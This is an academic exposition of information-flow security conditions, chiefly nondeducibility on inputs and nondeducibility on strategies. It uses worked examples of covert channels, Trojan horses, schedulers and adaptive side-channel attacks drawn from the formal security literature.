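This grid assumes that High uses a particular code. Cassez and colleagues note that Low must know both the system and High's strategy to deduce the secret. If High might instead be typing at random, a 1 on Low's screen would not show that High meant to send a 1.

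The prior agreement between High and Low only specifies how High will encode a bit. They can make it before High knows the secret z, and it is the same whether z is 0 or 1, so by itself it gives Low no information about z. Low learns z only when the system delivers the bit. If both users are programs planted by the same attacker, the attacker can write the encoding into both, so they don't need to communicate separately to agree on it.

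Halpern and O'Neill argue that the underlying condition is sound, but that people apply it to a model of the system that treats High's inputs and outputs as everything relevant about High. Such a model leaves out the rule High is following and the message High wants to send. If High's state includes a protocol for sending a particular string, then a low view can rule out some of High's possible states, and the system correctly fails the condition.

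O'Neill and colleagues similarly conclude from the program that the system must protect the function High uses to choose inputs. Both accounts keep Sutherland's general test but change what must stay hidden. Wittbold and Johnson's version, nondeducibility on strategies, requires that Low be unable to rule out any strategy High might be following.

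## What does nondeducibility on strategies require?

Wittbold and Johnson's condition treats High's strategy as the secret, which Low tries to work out from the low view. A system satisfies nondeducibility on strategies if every low view that can occur under one of High's strategies can also occur under all the others. If some low view can occur under one strategy but not another, Low can sometimes tell the two apart, and High can use them to send a bit.

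### Strategies and the runs they allow

Cassez and colleagues define a high strategy for their clocked machines as a function π that maps each possible high view to one of High's actions. A strategy can use everything in the view, but nothing that High has not seen. If two runs have looked the same to High so far, π must therefore choose the same action in both.

Write a run as s₀a₁s₁…aₙsₙ, where the sᵢ are states and aᵢ is the pair of actions that High and Low take at step i. The run is consistent with π if, for every i from 0 to n − 1,

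High's action in aᵢ₊₁ = π(High's view of s₀a₁s₁…aᵢsᵢ).

A strategy π fixes only High's actions. It leaves Low's actions and the system's own choices open, so one strategy usually allows many runs. Since the machine is input-enabled, a run can always continue with whatever action π picks, so every strategy has runs of every length.

A strategy must depend only on High's view, not on the state of the system. The leaking program becomes harmless if we delete the line that shows x to High. But if a strategy could still depend on x, High could "type x" without having seen it, Low would receive only 0s, and we would wrongly reject the program.

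Chatzikokolakis, Knight and Panangaden describe the same problem for schedulers, which choose a system's next step when several are possible, in *Epistemic Strategies and Games on Concurrent Processes* (2009). Their example is a voting system that collects votes for two candidates, then lists everyone who voted, in an arbitrary order. A scheduler that could see the votes could list one candidate's supporters first. If we had to guard against such schedulers, we could never show that the system keeps votes anonymous. They therefore let each player's strategy depend only on what that player knows.

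### The condition and its equivalent form

Let V(π) be the set of low views that occur in runs consistent with π. Nondeducibility on strategies requires

V(π₁) = V(π₂), for all high strategies π₁ and π₂.

Now let V be the set of *all* low views that can occur in the system. The condition is equivalent to

V(π) = V, for every high strategy π.

If every strategy allows every possible low view, then any two strategies allow the same ones. For the converse, suppose any two strategies allow the same low views. Take any strategy π and any low view v in V. Since v is possible, it occurs in some run r. High could follow a blind strategy that repeats its actions from r, whatever the screen shows. The run r is consistent with this strategy, so the strategy allows v. By assumption, π allows v too.

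The second form is easier to use because we can check each strategy separately. It also fits Sutherland's grid, with a row for each low view and a column for each high strategy instead of each high input sequence. We mark a cell if some run has that low view and is consistent with that strategy, and the system passes if every cell is marked. With input sequences, we had to treat runs of different lengths separately, because a shared clock lets Low rule out sequences of the wrong length. We don't need to do this with strategies, because a strategy gives High an action after every view and so has no length.

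An empty cell is a low view that High can avoid by following a particular strategy. *HyperATL* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2022) uses this idea to express the condition in a logic for games. The formula requires that, for every run, High has no strategy that avoids the run's low outputs when Low's inputs stay the same. However, strategies in this logic can depend on the whole system state, so the formula is too strict if the state contains something relevant that High cannot see. *Hyper Strategy Logic* (Beutner and Finkbeiner, 2024) presents a later logic that can add the missing restriction that a player must choose the same action whenever two runs look the same to that player.

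### The leaking program and its harmless twin

The leaking program shows x to High before High types, and the harmless version shows it afterwards. In the leaking program, High can type whatever bit is on the screen, so that Low receives only 0s. Over three rounds, this strategy allows only one of the eight possible low views, 000. One such strategy is enough for the program to fail, even though every blind strategy allows all eight views.

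The twin passes because, as the previous section showed, Low might receive any sequence of bits whatever rule High uses to choose inputs.

For example, suppose High types 0 in the first round and then always types the bit the screen showed in the round before. Over two rounds, all four low views are still possible:

| Low receives | High types first | First x | High types second | Second x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
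| 00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 01 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 11 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

High's second input depends on the first x, so this is not a blind strategy. But the program combines that input with a new bit that High has not yet seen, so High still cannot control what Low receives.

The printer that can give a false alarm at any step also passes, because a page that Low sends may print or may bring up "busy" whatever strategy High follows.

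### Why it implies nondeducibility on inputs

Any system that satisfies nondeducibility on strategies also satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. Cassez and colleagues prove this with blind strategies. Given any possible low view v with n actions and any sequence α of n high actions, High can follow the blind strategy that plays α for the first n steps and then repeats some arbitrary action. Under nondeducibility on strategies, every strategy allows every possible low view, so some run consistent with this strategy has the low view v. High's actions in that run are exactly α, so v does not rule out α. This holds for every such v and α, so Low can never rule out any high sequence of the same length as its view.

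The converse is false, because the leaking program satisfies nondeducibility on inputs but not nondeducibility on strategies. The proof uses only blind strategies, and nondeducibility on inputs is the same as nondeducibility on strategies restricted to blind ones.

Clark and Hunt make this kind of restriction explicit by defining security relative to a set of strategies that users might follow. A larger set gives a condition at least as strong, because more strategies have to look the same to Low. If users can only supply input streams fixed in advance, the condition is essentially nondeducibility on inputs.

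We could enlarge the set of strategies further by letting a strategy offer High several acceptable inputs, from which High picks one arbitrarily. Cassez and colleagues point out that this would not change the condition. Leaving more choices open can only add to the low views a strategy allows, so if every strategy that picks a single input allows every possible low view, every looser strategy does too. Clark and Hunt prove a similar result for their programs.

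### A version for interactive programs

O'Neill and colleagues adapted the condition to programs that exchange inputs and outputs with users while running. Each user has a strategy, which determines the next number the user types based on what has happened on that user's channel. Users at the same level might work together, so a single user represents everyone at each level, high or low.

In their definition, Low and High each have a strategy. We start the program with any values in its variables and let Low follow any strategy. We then keep those starting values and Low's strategy fixed, and replace High's strategy with any other. The program is secure if every sequence of inputs and outputs that could occur on Low's channel before the replacement could still occur afterwards.

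Low's strategy has to stay fixed because a change in what Low types would also change what happens on the low channel. The version for clocked machines needs no low strategy because Low's view already records Low's actions, so if two runs have the same low view, Low acted the same way in both.

O'Neill and colleagues first stated this definition for programs without random or arbitrary choices. Clark and Hunt apply essentially the same definition to programs that do make such choices, where it correctly accepts the harmless twin and rejects the leaking program. O'Neill and colleagues instead changed their definition for these programs, because a secure program can become insecure if someone later removes some of its choices. Their new version requires the program to be secure for every way of fixing all its choices in advance. Clark and Hunt note that this version cannot distinguish the twins.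 It rejects both because if we fix x at 0, for instance, Low receives exactly the bit High types, whether High sees x before or after typing.

### What the definition protects and what it leaves out

The original definition protects the rule High uses to choose inputs. This covers the inputs and any message High encodes in them, even if the message never enters the program.

However, the definition does not protect the initial values of variables. A program that sends Low a variable's initial value counts as secure, but it would not if it first read that value from High. O'Neill and colleagues assume that High can affect the program only through the high channel. If High also sets the initial values, we can model this by adding commands at the start that read them from High.

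Like nondeducibility on inputs, the definition fails to protect secrets that the system generates. This version also leaves out timing, so users know the order of events on their own channel but not when they happened. A program could delay its reply to Low whenever High types 1 and still pass. O'Neill and colleagues suggest adding a "tick" that users observe at every step, or marking each event with its time. Strategies could then depend on time as well. The clocked version already catches this leak, because a delay changes Low's view.

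A program that may run forever can also leak information. O'Neill and colleagues give one that reads a number from High, then loops forever if the number is 0 and sends Low a 1 otherwise. Low can receive the 1 if High types 5, but not if High types 0, so the program fails nondeducibility on strategies. Low learns something only when the 1 arrives, because users cannot tell a program that has stopped responding from one that is still working.

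Clark and Hunt describe a program that shows why this assumption matters. It reads a bit from High, then arbitrarily picks either that bit or the number 1. If it picks a 1, it sends Low a 0, but if it picks a 0, it loops forever. Whatever High types, Low might receive the 0 or might still be waiting, so the program passes. But the program can loop forever only if High types 0, so if Low could tell that it was stuck, Low would know what High had typed.

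The definition is still possibilistic. O'Neill and colleagues describe a program that reads a number from High and sends Low a bit. The bit is 0 with 99% probability if the number is even and 1% probability if it is odd. Every high strategy allows Low to receive either bit, so the program passes, even though the bit nearly always reveals whether the number was even. To catch such leaks, they add a separate condition, which requires the probability of each low sequence to be the same whatever strategy High follows.

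### What Low could deduce by knowing the strategy

In the previous section, Low could read the message only by knowing how High encoded it. *An Epistemic Strategy Logic* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2014) makes this knowledge explicit by including each user's strategy in the description of the system's state. We can then ask what Low can deduce from the low view alone, and what Low could deduce if it also knew another user's strategy.

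Their example is a cipher with four participants. A high sender has a secret bit s. An encryption component on the high side sees s and a secret key bit k, and can choose to send either s XOR k or the opposite bit on a public channel. A high receiver sees the key and the channel. Low sees only the channel and cannot influence anything.

If the component always sends s XOR k, and everyone knows this, the receiver can recover s but Low learns nothing. If the component instead sends s XOR k when k is 0 and the opposite bit when k is 1, it always sends the secret s itself, unencrypted. If Low sees a 1 but does not know which strategy the component is using, Low still cannot deduce s, because the 1 might be properly encrypted. But if Low knows that the component is using the second strategy, Low knows that s is 1. Huang and van der Meyden suggest that Low might know this because Low has infected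 the component with a virus that carries out the strategy.

They express nondeducibility on strategies as

D_∅ ∀x ¬K_Lo ¬e_σ(Hi)(x).

Here K_Lo means "Low knows that", and e_σ(Hi)(x) means "High is using the same strategy as in state x". D_∅ means the rest of the formula holds at every point in every run. The formula therefore means that Low can never rule out any strategy High might be using. Huang and van der Meyden mostly study users who reason only from what they currently see, but they note that for security the formula is best read as applying to users who remember everything.

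The formula does not assume that Low knows High's strategy, but the condition protects High even if Low knows what each strategy would signal. Suppose Low knows that High will follow strategy π₀ to send a 0 and π₁ to send a 1. If the system satisfies the condition, every view Low might have is possible under both strategies, so Low cannot deduce the bit. If the system fails the condition, some low view is possible under one strategy but not under another. High and Low can agree to use those two strategies as their code, and Low learns the bit whenever that view occurs. The view may not occur every time, so High cannot necessarily send messages reliably.

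The cipher fails nondeducibility on strategies when we treat the encryption component as High. The component sees both s and k, so it can follow a strategy that always puts 0 on the channel, or one that always puts 1. A low user who sees a 1 can rule out the always-0 strategy.

Others have described the condition in terms of knowledge. Halpern and O'Neill show that it is a special case of their general definition of secrecy, which concerns what Low must never know. Dima and Enea (2007) build on their work in *Nondeduciblity on strategies in the temporal logic of knowledge*, characterising the condition with axioms for formulas that describe sets of strategies.

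### Is this too cautious if nobody is conspiring?

The condition can reject a system because of a strategy that no real user would follow. Suppose only honest clerks use the leaking program, and they type in figures from a printed list and ignore the bit on the screen. They follow blind strategies, so Low learns nothing about the figures. Nondeducibility on inputs would accept the program, and it might seem unreasonable to reject it because a clerk *could* send messages.

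One reply is that the clerk's computer may contain a Trojan horse, which can follow any strategy its author chooses. This reply still depends on a conspiracy, though one between programs. Clark and Hunt give another reply, using an example by David Sands in which an honest user leaks a secret by accident.

Alice enters her credit card number on a website. The site assures her that it will never send the number to Bob, and can back this up with a proof that it satisfies nondeducibility on inputs. It then shows her a "special offer" code and invites her to enter it later for a discount. Alice doesn't know that the code is her card number, encrypted. When she enters it, the site decrypts it and sends the card number to Bob, who has entered nothing himself.

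In a version with a one-bit card number x, the site picks a random bit k and shows Alice the code k XOR x. It later reads a bit y from Alice and sends Bob k XOR y. If Alice enters the code correctly, y equals k XOR x, so Bob receives x. The proof is still correct, because whichever bit Bob receives, Alice could have typed any of the four combinations of x and y. But the site fails nondeducibility on strategies. If Alice types 0 and then enters whatever code she is given, Bob can receive only 0, and if she types 1 first, he can receive only 1.

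Bob has to know Alice's strategy to read the number, but he doesn't need to arrange it with her. The site displays instructions, and he can expect a customer who wants the discount to follow them. So when High's responses are predictable, it is reasonable to assume that Low knows how High will behave. The clerks are safe because they ignore the screen, but people using computers often respond to what they see.

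The condition covers every function from views to inputs, including, as Clark and Hunt note, functions that no program could compute. Including them does not make the condition stricter if High has only finitely many possible inputs and observations at each step. If a strategy prevents a low view that is n steps long, only High's choices in the first n steps matter. There are finitely many of these choices, so a program could look them up in a table.

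Clark and Hunt's definition allows a less strict option, which is to consider only the strategies that High might plausibly follow. This could make sense if the high side is a simple device whose program somebody has checked. But if it runs unchecked software, nobody can be sure which strategies to leave out.

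## When do strategies make a difference?

The leaking program picks a random bit that Low cannot predict, shows it to High, and waits for High's input before sending Low anything. If the bit appears too late, High cannot control what Low receives, as the harmless twin showed.

If we remove the random choice, the program still leaks, but it now fails the weaker condition, nondeducibility on inputs, so we can reject it without considering strategies. Suppose x is always 0. Low then receives exactly the bit High types, so High can still send any message, and Low can deduce High's input. The program also fails if Low supplies x. High can still look at x and adjust y, but Low knows x too and can work out y from the bit it receives.

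### Four kinds of strategy

Clark and Hunt prove that this holds for deterministic programs in general. They compare four classes of strategy:

| Class | What the next input may depend on | Inputs allowed at each point |
|---|---|---|
| Stream | How many inputs the user has already supplied | One |
| Narrow | Everything that has happened on the user's own channel | One |
| Deterministic | Everything on the user's own channel and on lower channels | One |
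| General | The same as for deterministic strategies | One or more |

A user with a stream strategy reads inputs from a fixed list, so stream strategies are the blind strategies. O'Neill and colleagues use narrow strategies. Each class strictly contains the one above it, so security against any class implies security against those above it.

Deterministic and general strategies give the same condition, as the previous section explained. *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) contains a similar result for users who toss coins. Such users could toss all their coins before the run starts, then follow the deterministic strategy determined by the results.

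### Deterministic programs

Clark and Hunt's main theorem is that a deterministic program secure against stream strategies is secure against all strategies. A program is deterministic in their sense if its starting state and the inputs so far determine what it does next, so only the values that users type can vary.

To prove the theorem, suppose a deterministic program is insecure against deterministic strategies. Then High has two strategies, d and d′, such that Low gets some view v when High follows d but cannot get v when High follows d′, although Low follows the same strategy both times. Since the program and the users' strategies are deterministic, each of High's strategies produces only one run. If High instead takes the list of inputs it typed in either run and enters them in order, regardless of what the program outputs, the program receives the same input at every prompt and produces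 the same run. The two lists are therefore stream strategies that give Low different views, so the program is also insecure against stream strategies.

This sketch ignores the fact that Low may also respond to what it sees, and so may type different things in the two runs. A comparison of stream strategies has to use the same low list both times, so Clark and Hunt use Low's inputs from the first run. As long as Low has seen nothing that differs from v, its strategy would have chosen the same inputs in the second run. Once Low sees something different, the two views already differ, which is what the proof has to show.

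On a deterministic machine with a shared clock, the two users' action sequences together determine the low view. If every low view is compatible with every high sequence of the same length, Low's view depends only on Low's own actions, so no high strategy can affect it.

High gains nothing by watching a deterministic program because High can predict everything on the screen from the program, its starting state and Low's strategy. Whether Low knows the starting state also matters. Suppose the leaking program takes its random bits from a list stored in memory before the run, so that every step is deterministic. A Low who knows the list can recover High's inputs. But if Low does not know it, many starting states are possible, and High's inputs are as well hidden as before. The unpredictable choice is now made before the run instead of during it, and High can still exploit it. The theorem therefore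 applies to a system that uses a pseudorandom generator only if we assume that Low knows the seed.

### Watching Low's channel

Clark and Hunt conjectured that narrow strategies also give the same condition as general ones, even for programs that make random choices, and left the proof for future work. The conjecture is false. The following counterexample, which is not from their paper, uses only the values 0 and 1. The program picks x unpredictably, then does one of two things:

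- If x is 0, it sends Low a 0, reads y from High, and sends Low y.
- If x is 1, it reads y from High, sends Low a 0, and sends Low 1 − y.

Low always receives a 0 first, so only the second bit can carry a message. With a narrow strategy, High sees only the high channel, where nothing has happened before the program prompts for y. High must therefore type the same bit whether x is 0 or 1. Low's second bit equals x if High types 0, and is the opposite of x if High types 1. Low can receive either bit whichever narrow strategy High uses, so the program is secure against narrow strategies.

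If High can also watch Low's channel, High can work out x when the program prompts for y, because x is 0 if Low has already received a bit and 1 otherwise. High can make Low's second bit 0 every time by typing 0 when x is 0 and 1 when x is 1. Doing the opposite makes it 1 every time. The program is therefore insecure against deterministic strategies, so the two classes give different conditions.

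This matters in practice because the security policy lets information flow from low to high, so a Trojan horse on the high side may well be able to read Low's screen. O'Neill and colleagues assume that High cannot see the low channel, but mention that copying every low event to the high channel removes this restriction. Their condition would then reject this program too.

### Machines without a clock

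Cassez and colleagues remark that nondeducibility on inputs and nondeducibility on strategies coincide in asynchronous systems, where users share no clock. They credit this to Focardi and Gorrieri, who published a version in *A Classification of Security Properties for Process Algebras* (1995) for systems described in a notation for communicating programs, and to van der Meyden and Zhang, who proved it for state machines in *A Comparison of Semantic Models for Noninterference* (2008). The reason is easier to see for state machines.

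In these machines one user acts at a time, and either may act at any moment. Low cannot tell how much time has passed, so as far as Low knows, High may have acted any number of times between two of Low's actions, or not at all. Nondeducibility on inputs therefore requires every low view to be compatible with high input sequences of every length, including the empty one.

To establish nondeducibility, it is enough to check that every low view can occur when High does nothing. Suppose this holds, and let High perform any sequence of actions at the end of a run in which it had done nothing. If one of these actions changed what Low sees, Low would have a view that could not occur with High idle, which contradicts the assumption. So Low's view stays the same, and it is compatible with the added sequence.

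In these machines, nondeducibility on strategies is equivalent to the condition that every low view can occur in a run where High does nothing. A strategy specifies what High does when High acts, but it cannot guarantee that High gets to act, so a run in which High does nothing is consistent with every strategy. If every low view can occur in such a run, every strategy allows every low view, and the machine satisfies nondeducibility on strategies. Conversely, doing nothing is itself a strategy. If some low view cannot occur while High is idle, that strategy excludes it, and the machine fails nondeducibility on strategies.

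The proof works only if the machine is input-enabled. Van der Meyden and Zhang report that, in Focardi and Gorrieri's setting, neither condition implies the other if the system may refuse inputs. If a system never accepts a particular high input, no run contains that input, so the system fails nondeducibility on inputs even if High cannot affect Low.

High may also be able to refuse outputs. Focardi and Gorrieri (2001), in *Classification of Security Properties*, describe an access monitor that notifies High whenever Low writes to a high file, and waits for High to take each notice before serving anyone else. The monitor satisfies their weakest condition, which requires every low view to be possible without high inputs. But High can stop Low from making a second write by not taking the first notice, and so can send a signal without entering any input.

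### Why the leaking program is not an exception

The leaking program seems to be a counterexample to the equivalence. O'Neill and colleagues' model also has no clock, yet their program satisfies nondeducibility on inputs and fails nondeducibility on strategies.

The difference is that their program waits for an answer whenever it prompts High for input. Under the model's assumptions, High always answers eventually. When Low receives a third bit, Low knows that High has typed at least three times. The prompts keep High and Low roughly in step, as a clock would, although neither can measure time.

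We can test this explanation by applying the asynchronous definition to the leaking program. The definition requires that Low could have received a bit without High typing anything, which is impossible in this program. The program therefore fails nondeducibility on inputs in the asynchronous sense. It passes only the version for programs, which compares the values High might type and does not treat the number of inputs as secret. The two results don't conflict because they concern different input conditions.

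The asynchronous definition also rejects the harmless twin, and even a program that reads a number from High, ignores it and sends Low a 0. This is too strict if High must always answer, but if High can decline, Low learns from the 0 that High typed something. Rafnsson, Hedin and Sabelfeld (2012), in *Securing Interactive Programs*, point out that earlier research assumed that users are always ready to supply input, and that programs secure under this assumption can leak whether input was present. When several programs run at once, such leaks can grow to reveal a whole secret.

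We can also change the leaking program so that it no longer waits and Low can ask for a bit at any time. If High has typed y since Low's last request, Low receives x XOR y, and otherwise Low receives a random bit. The system then picks a new x, which High can look at whenever it likes. Low can now receive any sequence of bits while High is idle, so the system satisfies both conditions, as the theorem implies.

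But a High that always types before Low asks can still send any message without error. The system passes because High *might* be too slow, however unlikely that is. Asynchronous systems can therefore still be vulnerable to Trojan horses even though the two conditions coincide there, because the strategy condition does not account for High's ability to act in time. Van der Meyden and Zhang (2013), in *Information Flow in Systems with Schedulers*, likewise observe that leaving out the clock means assuming a rather weak attacker, since many practical attacks depend on timing.

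### Clocks and schedules

On the clocked machines of Cassez and colleagues, High and Low both act at every step, so High cannot be skipped. We could give High an action that means "do nothing", but High would still have to choose it as part of a strategy. A run in which High is idle is then consistent only with strategies in which High chooses that action, so the proof for asynchronous machines no longer works.

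The conditions can differ even when the users never act simultaneously. Van der Meyden and Zhang's 2013 paper studies machines with a shared clock and a scheduler that lets one user act at a time. In one example, Low and High alternate, starting with Low, and the machine otherwise leaks in the same way as the 1990 counterexample. High can use the leak because the schedule guarantees High a turn.

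The same paper shows how much security can depend on the schedule. High, Low and the operating system share a buffer that holds one message. When the operating system runs, it sends any user's message in the buffer. If the buffer is empty, the system puts in its own data, which it may keep there or remove on later turns. A user who tries to write gets the reply "full" if the buffer holds a user's message. If the buffer holds the system's data, the system clears the buffer and tells the user to retry.

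| Repeating schedule | What Low can learn by trying to write | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|
| High, Low, system | "Full" means that High has just written | Fail |
| High twice, system twice, Low twice, system twice | Success means that High left no message | Fail |
| High twice, system three times, Low twice, system three times | Nothing about High | Pass |

With three turns, the system can send High's message, fill the buffer, and then either empty it or not, so Low may get either reply whatever High did. With only two turns, it can't empty the buffer again after sending High's message.

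If the schedule is unpredictable, a system can pass the strategy condition because High may be skipped. Suppose Low has a turn, then the system, then either High or the system, then the system again. Low writes successfully on two turns in a row. If High had the turn in between, High must have written a message, because otherwise the system would have filled the empty buffer and Low would have been told to retry. But if the system had that turn, it could have filled the buffer and then emptied it. Every low view can occur without High, so no strategy excludes any of them.

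But if Low finds out that High had a turn, it also learns what High did with it. The system fails a strict input condition, which requires that, for any number of actions High may have taken, Low cannot rule out any sequence of that length. This reverses the usual order, because the system passes the strategy condition but fails the input one. Van der Meyden and Zhang therefore add a stricter strategy condition, which also protects High if Low learns the schedule, and the system fails it. When the schedule is fixed in advance, Low can work it out anyway, so the looser and stricter versions give the same result.

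| System | Do the two conditions differ? |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, with a known starting state | No |
| Makes unpredictable choices and waits for High's input | Yes, the strategy condition is stricter |
| No clock, input-enabled, High may act or stay idle unseen | No |
| No clock, may refuse inputs | Yes, neither implies the other |
| Shared clock, unpredictable choices, High acts at every step or on a fixed schedule | Yes, the strategy condition is stricter |
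| Shared clock, schedule may skip High | Yes, and the looser strategy condition does not imply the strict input condition |

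## What can an observer gain by probing?

In the 1990 counterexample, only High acts and Low just observes. Attackers on the low side can usually act too, for example by guessing passwords, sending pages to a shared printer or sending a database a series of queries. Low is probing when it chooses its inputs to learn about High from what happens next.

Low may not be the only active party. Three parties can act against High's secrets, and they control different things:

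| Who acts | What they control | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A colluder on the high side | High's inputs | A Trojan horse that responds to High's screen to send Low a message |
| A probing observer | Low's inputs | A low user who guesses passwords |
| A tamperer | The system's code or data | Someone who switches off the shared printer's false alarms |

Nondeducibility on strategies protects against the colluder. The weaker condition, nondeducibility on inputs, is enough to prevent a probing observer from ruling out anything about High, provided High does not respond to something that Low cannot see. Neither condition protects against the tamperer, because both are defined for a fixed set of possible runs.

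### Probing without help

On the clocked machines of Cassez and colleagues, a probing plan is a rule ρ that determines Low's next action from its view so far. Suppose High plays a fixed sequence of actions α while Low follows ρ and ends up with the view v. Low wants to rule out some other sequence α′ of the same length.

By nondeducibility on inputs, some run contains both v and α′. Since v records all of Low's actions, and ρ selects each one using only the part of v that came before it, ρ would select the same actions in this run. The run could therefore have happened with Low following ρ and High playing α′, so Low cannot rule out α′.

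This works for every plan Low could follow. The definition needs no separate clause about probing because it covers every view Low could obtain, including views that take a long and unlikely series of probes to reach.

For the same reason, nobody can check a system for leaks just by watching a low user who sends no input. The printer without false alarms, for example, leaks only when Low sends a page. Probing can expose a leak only in a system that already fails the condition.

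Low also knows which strategy it is following, and might be able to deduce more from that. Huang and van der Meyden's logic has an operator for what an agent can deduce from its state and strategy together. If Low remembers its whole view, knowing the strategy adds nothing, since the view already contains every action the strategy chose. But it can help a Low that forgets. For example, a user who sees "no match" and has forgotten their guess cannot rule out any password. But if they know that they always guess 7, they can rule out 7.

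So far High has played a fixed sequence. The argument still works if High answers Low's questions, as long as the answers depend only on a secret and on things in Low's view. Suppose Low has the view v. For any other value of the secret, v determines what High would have typed at each step. By nondeducibility on inputs, some run contains v and exactly those inputs, so Low cannot rule out that value.

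Low can therefore rule something out only if High responds to information that Low does not have, such as a random bit on High's screen. Probing may still make some high inputs more *likely* than others, but a possibilistic condition does not cover differences in likelihood.

### When the target reacts

David Sands's example of the "special offer" code, as told by Clark and Hunt, has a target who responds to hidden information without meaning any harm. The website shows Alice the code k XOR x, where x is her one-bit card number and k is a random bit, and later sends Bob k XOR y, where y is the bit she types. There are eight possible runs:

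| Card number x | Code shown to Alice | Alice types y | Bob receives | Did Alice copy the code? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |

Each bit that Bob might receive occurs with every combination of x and y. But if Alice copies the code, only the four runs marked "yes" remain, and in all four Bob receives the card number.

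The argument about lone probing needs a run in which Bob's view is the same but the card number is different. Such runs exist, but Alice miscopies the code in all of them.

In this example, the site in effect probes Alice for Bob by showing her a code that prompts a useful reply. Nobody fits neatly into the table of active parties, because Alice is not colluding, Bob types nothing, and nobody tampers with the site after someone proves that it satisfies nondeducibility on inputs.

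Low can also do the probing itself, as in the following system, which is a constructed example and not one from the literature. High holds two secret bits, z₁ and z₂. Each round has four steps:

1. Low sends a number q, either 1 or 2.
2. The system picks a random bit x and shows High both q and x.
3. High types y = z_q XOR x.
4. The system sends Low x XOR y.

High might be a records program whose author believed that x was an encryption key. The program encrypts every answer with the bit it receives, but the system removes the encryption before passing the answer to Low. Low receives x XOR z_q XOR x = z_q, which is the secret it asked for. If z₁ is 1 and z₂ is 0, there are four ways a round can go:

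| Low asks for | x | High types | Low receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| z₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| z₁ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| z₂ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| z₂ | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The system satisfies nondeducibility on inputs, which covers every input High could type, including inputs that break the rule in step 3. As in the 1990 counterexample, for any bit l that Low receives and any y that High types, the system may have picked x = l XOR y.

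Here Low chooses what it learns, whereas High made that choice in the counterexample. Low can read both secrets in two rounds, and if High held a thousand bits, Low could read whichever one it wanted without reading the others first.

The leak occurs because High responds to x, which Low cannot see, as well as to q. If High typed z_q and ignored x, Low would receive z_q XOR x, and a fair random x would hide the secret completely.

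Nondeducibility on strategies rejects the website and also the constructed system. To see this, compare High's strategy when z₁ is 0 with its strategy when z₁ is 1, keeping z₂ the same. If Low asks for z₁, it can receive a 1 under the second strategy but never under the first.

If Low only ever asked for z₂, it could not tell those two strategies apart. The condition still detects the leak, because the set of low views that a strategy allows includes the views Low could get from any series of questions. The version by O'Neill and colleagues covers the same cases, because it lets Low follow any strategy. A system that passes either version is therefore safe, in the possibilistic sense, even when High reacts and Low probes.

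### Choosing questions one at a time

Many systems fail nondeducibility by design. Password checkers have to tell users whether a guess was right, and a device that uses a secret key may take longer with some keys than with others. Low can learn something from such systems without help from High, and it learns faster when it chooses its questions well.

*An Information-Theoretic Model for Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks* (Köpf and Basin, 2007) describes an attacker who picks each question after seeing the answers to the earlier ones. A side channel is a physical by-product of a computation, such as its running time or power consumption. The device under attack holds a fixed key k. The attacker sends it a message m and observes f(k, m), where f is a function the attacker knows. In a timing attack, for example, f(k, m) is the time the device takes to process m with k.

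Each message divides the possible keys into blocks, where keys in the same block would produce the same observation. The observation therefore reveals which block contains the key. An attack strategy is a tree that starts with the set of all keys. At each step, the attacker sends a message, keeps only the keys in the block that matches the observation, and chooses the next message based on the keys that remain.

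If we treat the key as the high input in this model, the device satisfies nondeducibility only if every message puts all the keys into a single block. Then no observation excludes any key, so no tree of questions can narrow down the possible keys.

Köpf and Basin's example has four keys, numbered 1 to 4, and three messages:

| Message | Blocks of keys |
|---|---|
| a | {1} and {2, 3, 4} |
| b | {1, 2} and {3, 4} |
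| c | {1, 2, 3} and {4} |

An adaptive attacker can always find the key with two messages. The attacker first sends b, which shows whether the key is one of 1 and 2 or one of 3 and 4. The attacker then sends a to separate 1 from 2, or c to separate 3 from 4.

An attacker who has to choose both messages in advance cannot always find the key. Sending a and b does not distinguish key 3 from key 4, sending b and c does not distinguish 1 from 2, and sending a and c does not distinguish 2 from 3. This attacker needs all three messages to be sure of finding the key.

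*Synthesis of Adaptive Side-Channel Attacks*, by Phan, Bang and colleagues, models an adaptive attacker as a strategy and a non-adaptive one as a blind strategy, with Low now following the strategy in both cases. Their tool analyses Java programs and generates the most informative attack of a given length.

Their work covers programs that let an attacker solve for one part of a secret at a time. For example, some password checkers compare a guess with the password one character at a time and stop at the first mistake, so they take slightly longer to respond when more of the guess is right. An attacker who can measure this needs at most ten guesses for each digit of a four-digit code, or forty in all. Without the timing information, the attacker might need all 10,000.

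Adaptivity does not always help an attacker. If a password checker reveals only whether a guess is right, a list of different guesses written in advance works as well as an adaptive search. Each failure rules out only the guess that failed, so it gives the attacker no reason to reorder the rest. *Quantitative Information Flow and Side Channels* (Bultan, 2021) describes a brute-force password search as adaptive because the attacker avoids repeating earlier guesses, but a list written in advance can also avoid repeats.

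At the other extreme, *Quantitative information flow under generic leakage functions and adaptive adversaries* (Boreale and Pampaloni, 2015) describes a game in which one of N envelopes contains a secret bit and every other envelope contains a note identifying that envelope. A player who reads the notes finds the bit after opening at most two envelopes, while a player who opens them in a fixed order may have to open about N.

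Boreale and Pampaloni prove a limit on this advantage for systems that have no memory of earlier questions. Suppose an observer following an adaptive strategy asks at most *l* questions in a run, and the strategy contains *h* different questions across all its branches. Then asking a fixed list of *h* × *l* questions reveals at least as much. The list contains each of the *h* questions *l* times, so it includes everything the observer could have asked on any branch. The order does not matter, because earlier questions do not affect later answers. If the system is also deterministic, repeating a question reveals nothing new, so asking each of the *h* questions once is enough.

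They also show that, with no limit on the number of questions, the best adaptive and non-adaptive strategies reveal the same amount of information. For these systems, choosing each question based on earlier answers lets an attacker learn faster, but not learn more in total.

This result fails for systems with memory. Suppose a system shows the low user a random bit and then accepts one entry. If the entry matches the bit, the system reveals a secret, and otherwise it locks permanently. A user who reads the screen gets the secret every time, but one who follows a fixed list of entries gets it only half the time, however long the list is. O'Neill and colleagues mention a real example, challenge–response protocols, in which a program shows the user a challenge and the user cannot prepare the response in advance.

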